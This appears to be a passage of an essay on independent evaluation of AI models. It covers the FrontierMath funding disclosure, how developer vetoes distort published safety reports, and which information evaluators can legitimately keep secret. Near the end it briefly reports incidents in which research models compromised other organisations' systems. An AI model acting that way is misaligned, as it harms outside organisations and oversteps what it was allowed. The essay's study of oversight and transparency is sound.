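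The nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems, in November 2024. Earlier models had solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch published a revised version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. In January a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding.

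Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was still finalising. Until then, many people had assumed that only Epoch held the answers.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was funding it, without naming the company, and told others nothing about the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the contributors had signed confidentiality agreements that covered only the problems.

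The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before the launch of o3. It also needed written permission to share the problems, but could test any company's models on them and publish the scores. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, which means it had kept more from them than it had to.

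The damage was mainly to trust in the score. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) takes the quotation in its title from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who was describing how OpenAI had presented o3. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on the forum replied that outsiders couldn't check this, and that a company can benefit from testing successive versions of a model on a set of problems without training on them. None of this showed that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

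Once the arrangement was public, readers began to find mistakes in the explanation. Besiroglu's comment implied that Epoch already had a set of problems OpenAI had not seen, but a reader noticed that the lead mathematician had described the set as still in development. Epoch explained in a fuller statement that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

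Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Epoch had never needed to hide its funders for safety reasons, and Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

Similar arrangements that remain hidden are difficult to count. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers had done 68% of them internally, and some of the outside evaluators had funding from companies whose models they helped to test. But the paper includes only disclosed relationships, so a version from November 2024 would have listed FrontierMath as independent of OpenAI.

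### How a veto distorts the record

A veto can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. If evaluators complete 100 assessments, 20 of them adverse, and developers can block any report they dislike, readers may see none of the 20 adverse reports.

| Adverse reports blocked | Reports published | Adverse reports published | Adverse share readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
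| Half | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Nine in ten | 82 | 2 | 2% |

Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and developers block half of those 20 reports. Readers then see 10 adverse reports among 90 and conclude that about one assessment in nine finds a serious problem, when the true figure is one in five. Reading the 90 reports more carefully won't correct the error, because it comes from the ten that are missing.

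If evaluators had to announce every engagement before it began, readers could see that, for example, 100 engagements had produced only 90 reports. If ten of those reports were adverse, the adverse share of all engagements would be 10% if the missing reports were all favourable and 20% if they were all adverse. Readers who know that companies mostly block bad news would assume a figure close to 20%. They could also see which developers the missing reports concerned and ask them why. Developers would gain much less from a veto that attracted this attention, so they might block fewer reports.

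An assessment has to be announced before the developer knows the result. METR did not meet this condition, because companies could still withdraw silently after reading their private reports. Even early announcements reveal nothing about assessments that developers refused at the outset.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

A well-known result in economics, versions of which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, suggests that the veto should hardly matter. If everyone knows that a seller has information about a product and can easily prove it, buyers should treat the seller's silence as bad news.

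Imagine ten developers, each with a safety report that gives it a different whole-number grade from 1 to 10, where 10 is the safest. They can publish their reports or hide them, but they can't falsify them. If all ten stay silent, readers assume an average grade of 5.5, so the developers with grades 6 to 10 do better by publishing. Readers then know that the silent developers have grades from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 publish. The average of the rest is now 2, so the developer with grade 3 publishes, followed by the one with grade 2. Only the worst developer is still silent, and readers can work out its grade.

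The argument fails if readers don't know that a report exists. Suppose half of all models undergo a private assessment, an assessment would find a serious problem in 20% of models, and developers block half of the reports that find one. Out of 200 models, 100 have no assessment and ten have a blocked report, so readers see no report on 110. Of those 110, 30 have a serious problem (20 unassessed models and all ten with blocked reports). A reader who sees no report should therefore put the chance of a serious problem at 30 in 110, or 27%. If the developer had announced the assessment and then published nothing, the chance would be 100%, because developers in this example block only reports that find a serious problem.

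Outsiders can't distinguish a developer that withholds an adverse report from one that was never assessed. Requiring assessments to be announced would remove most of that ambiguity, but not all, because evaluators sometimes have legitimate reasons for silence. A report might describe an attack that still works, or the state might have classified it. If such cases are common, readers can't treat every missing report as an admission of bad results. A short public explanation for withholding the report would help, particularly if someone outside the company had checked it.

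Readers can also infer little from an evaluator's silence about one model when it is silent about all of them. CAISI has reportedly been under instructions since June 2026 not to publish reports on American models, so the lack of a report on one of them is no evidence that the model did badly.

### Separating necessary secrecy from company preference

Defenders of discretion can fairly object that the veto calculation assumes the same 100 assessments would take place under any rules. Suppose compulsory publication makes a quarter of developers refuse to take part, leaving 75 assessments and about 15 adverse results instead of 20. If developers fix 80% of the problems they learn about privately, discretion leads to 16 fixes, more than publication would achieve even if developers fixed every problem. If they fix only half privately, discretion leads to ten fixes, and publication does better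 if developers fix more than two-thirds of the published problems.

Outsiders know neither how often developers fix problems privately nor how many would refuse. Supporters of openness can therefore make their best reply, that the benefits of discretion are also private and the public has to take them on trust. Thorsten Holz's article in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, made a similar complaint about this year's incidents in which research models compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies with reporting the incidents, but pointed out that nobody outside could have discovered or verified what had happened.

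A developer's freedom to refuse access to evaluators also depends on the law. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Where the law requires an assessment, evaluators don't need to offer discretion to gain access, although they still have to protect genuine secrets.

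Whether information is a genuine secret depends on who its release would harm. If it would harm only the developer's reputation, the developer is keeping it secret by preference.

| What a developer may want to keep private | Whether access depends on secrecy |
|---|---|
| A working attack | Yes, until the developer has fixed the flaw |
| Detailed designs of safeguards and monitors | Usually, because attackers and competitors could use them |
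| The existence and abilities of an unreleased model | Until release, in most cases |
| The evaluator's overall conclusion | Not after release, unless it reveals one of the secrets above |
| The fact that an assessment took place | Not after release, unless the assessment is classified |
| Who paid, and who has access to the test data | No |

The September 2025 posts support this division. After fixing the ChatGPT Agent flaws, OpenAI published how many there were, what an attacker could have done with them and how often the attack worked. It also listed the kinds of access it had given UK AISI. OpenAI evidently thought this was safe to reveal within a few months of the tests, so only the technical detail needed lasting protection.

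Better working arrangements can further reduce the need for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods for evaluators who change jobs and having the developer screen material before it leaves the building. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, evaluators could in some respects be less likely to pass secrets to a competitor than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join one. Working arrangements can also protect the evaluator's confidential material. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

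The hypothetical uplift team could accept most of these restrictions. It could leave its transcripts on the developer's premises, withhold its prompting method until the fix is in place, and keep the model's name secret until launch. It could do all of this without letting the developer decide whether the public learns that novices did better.
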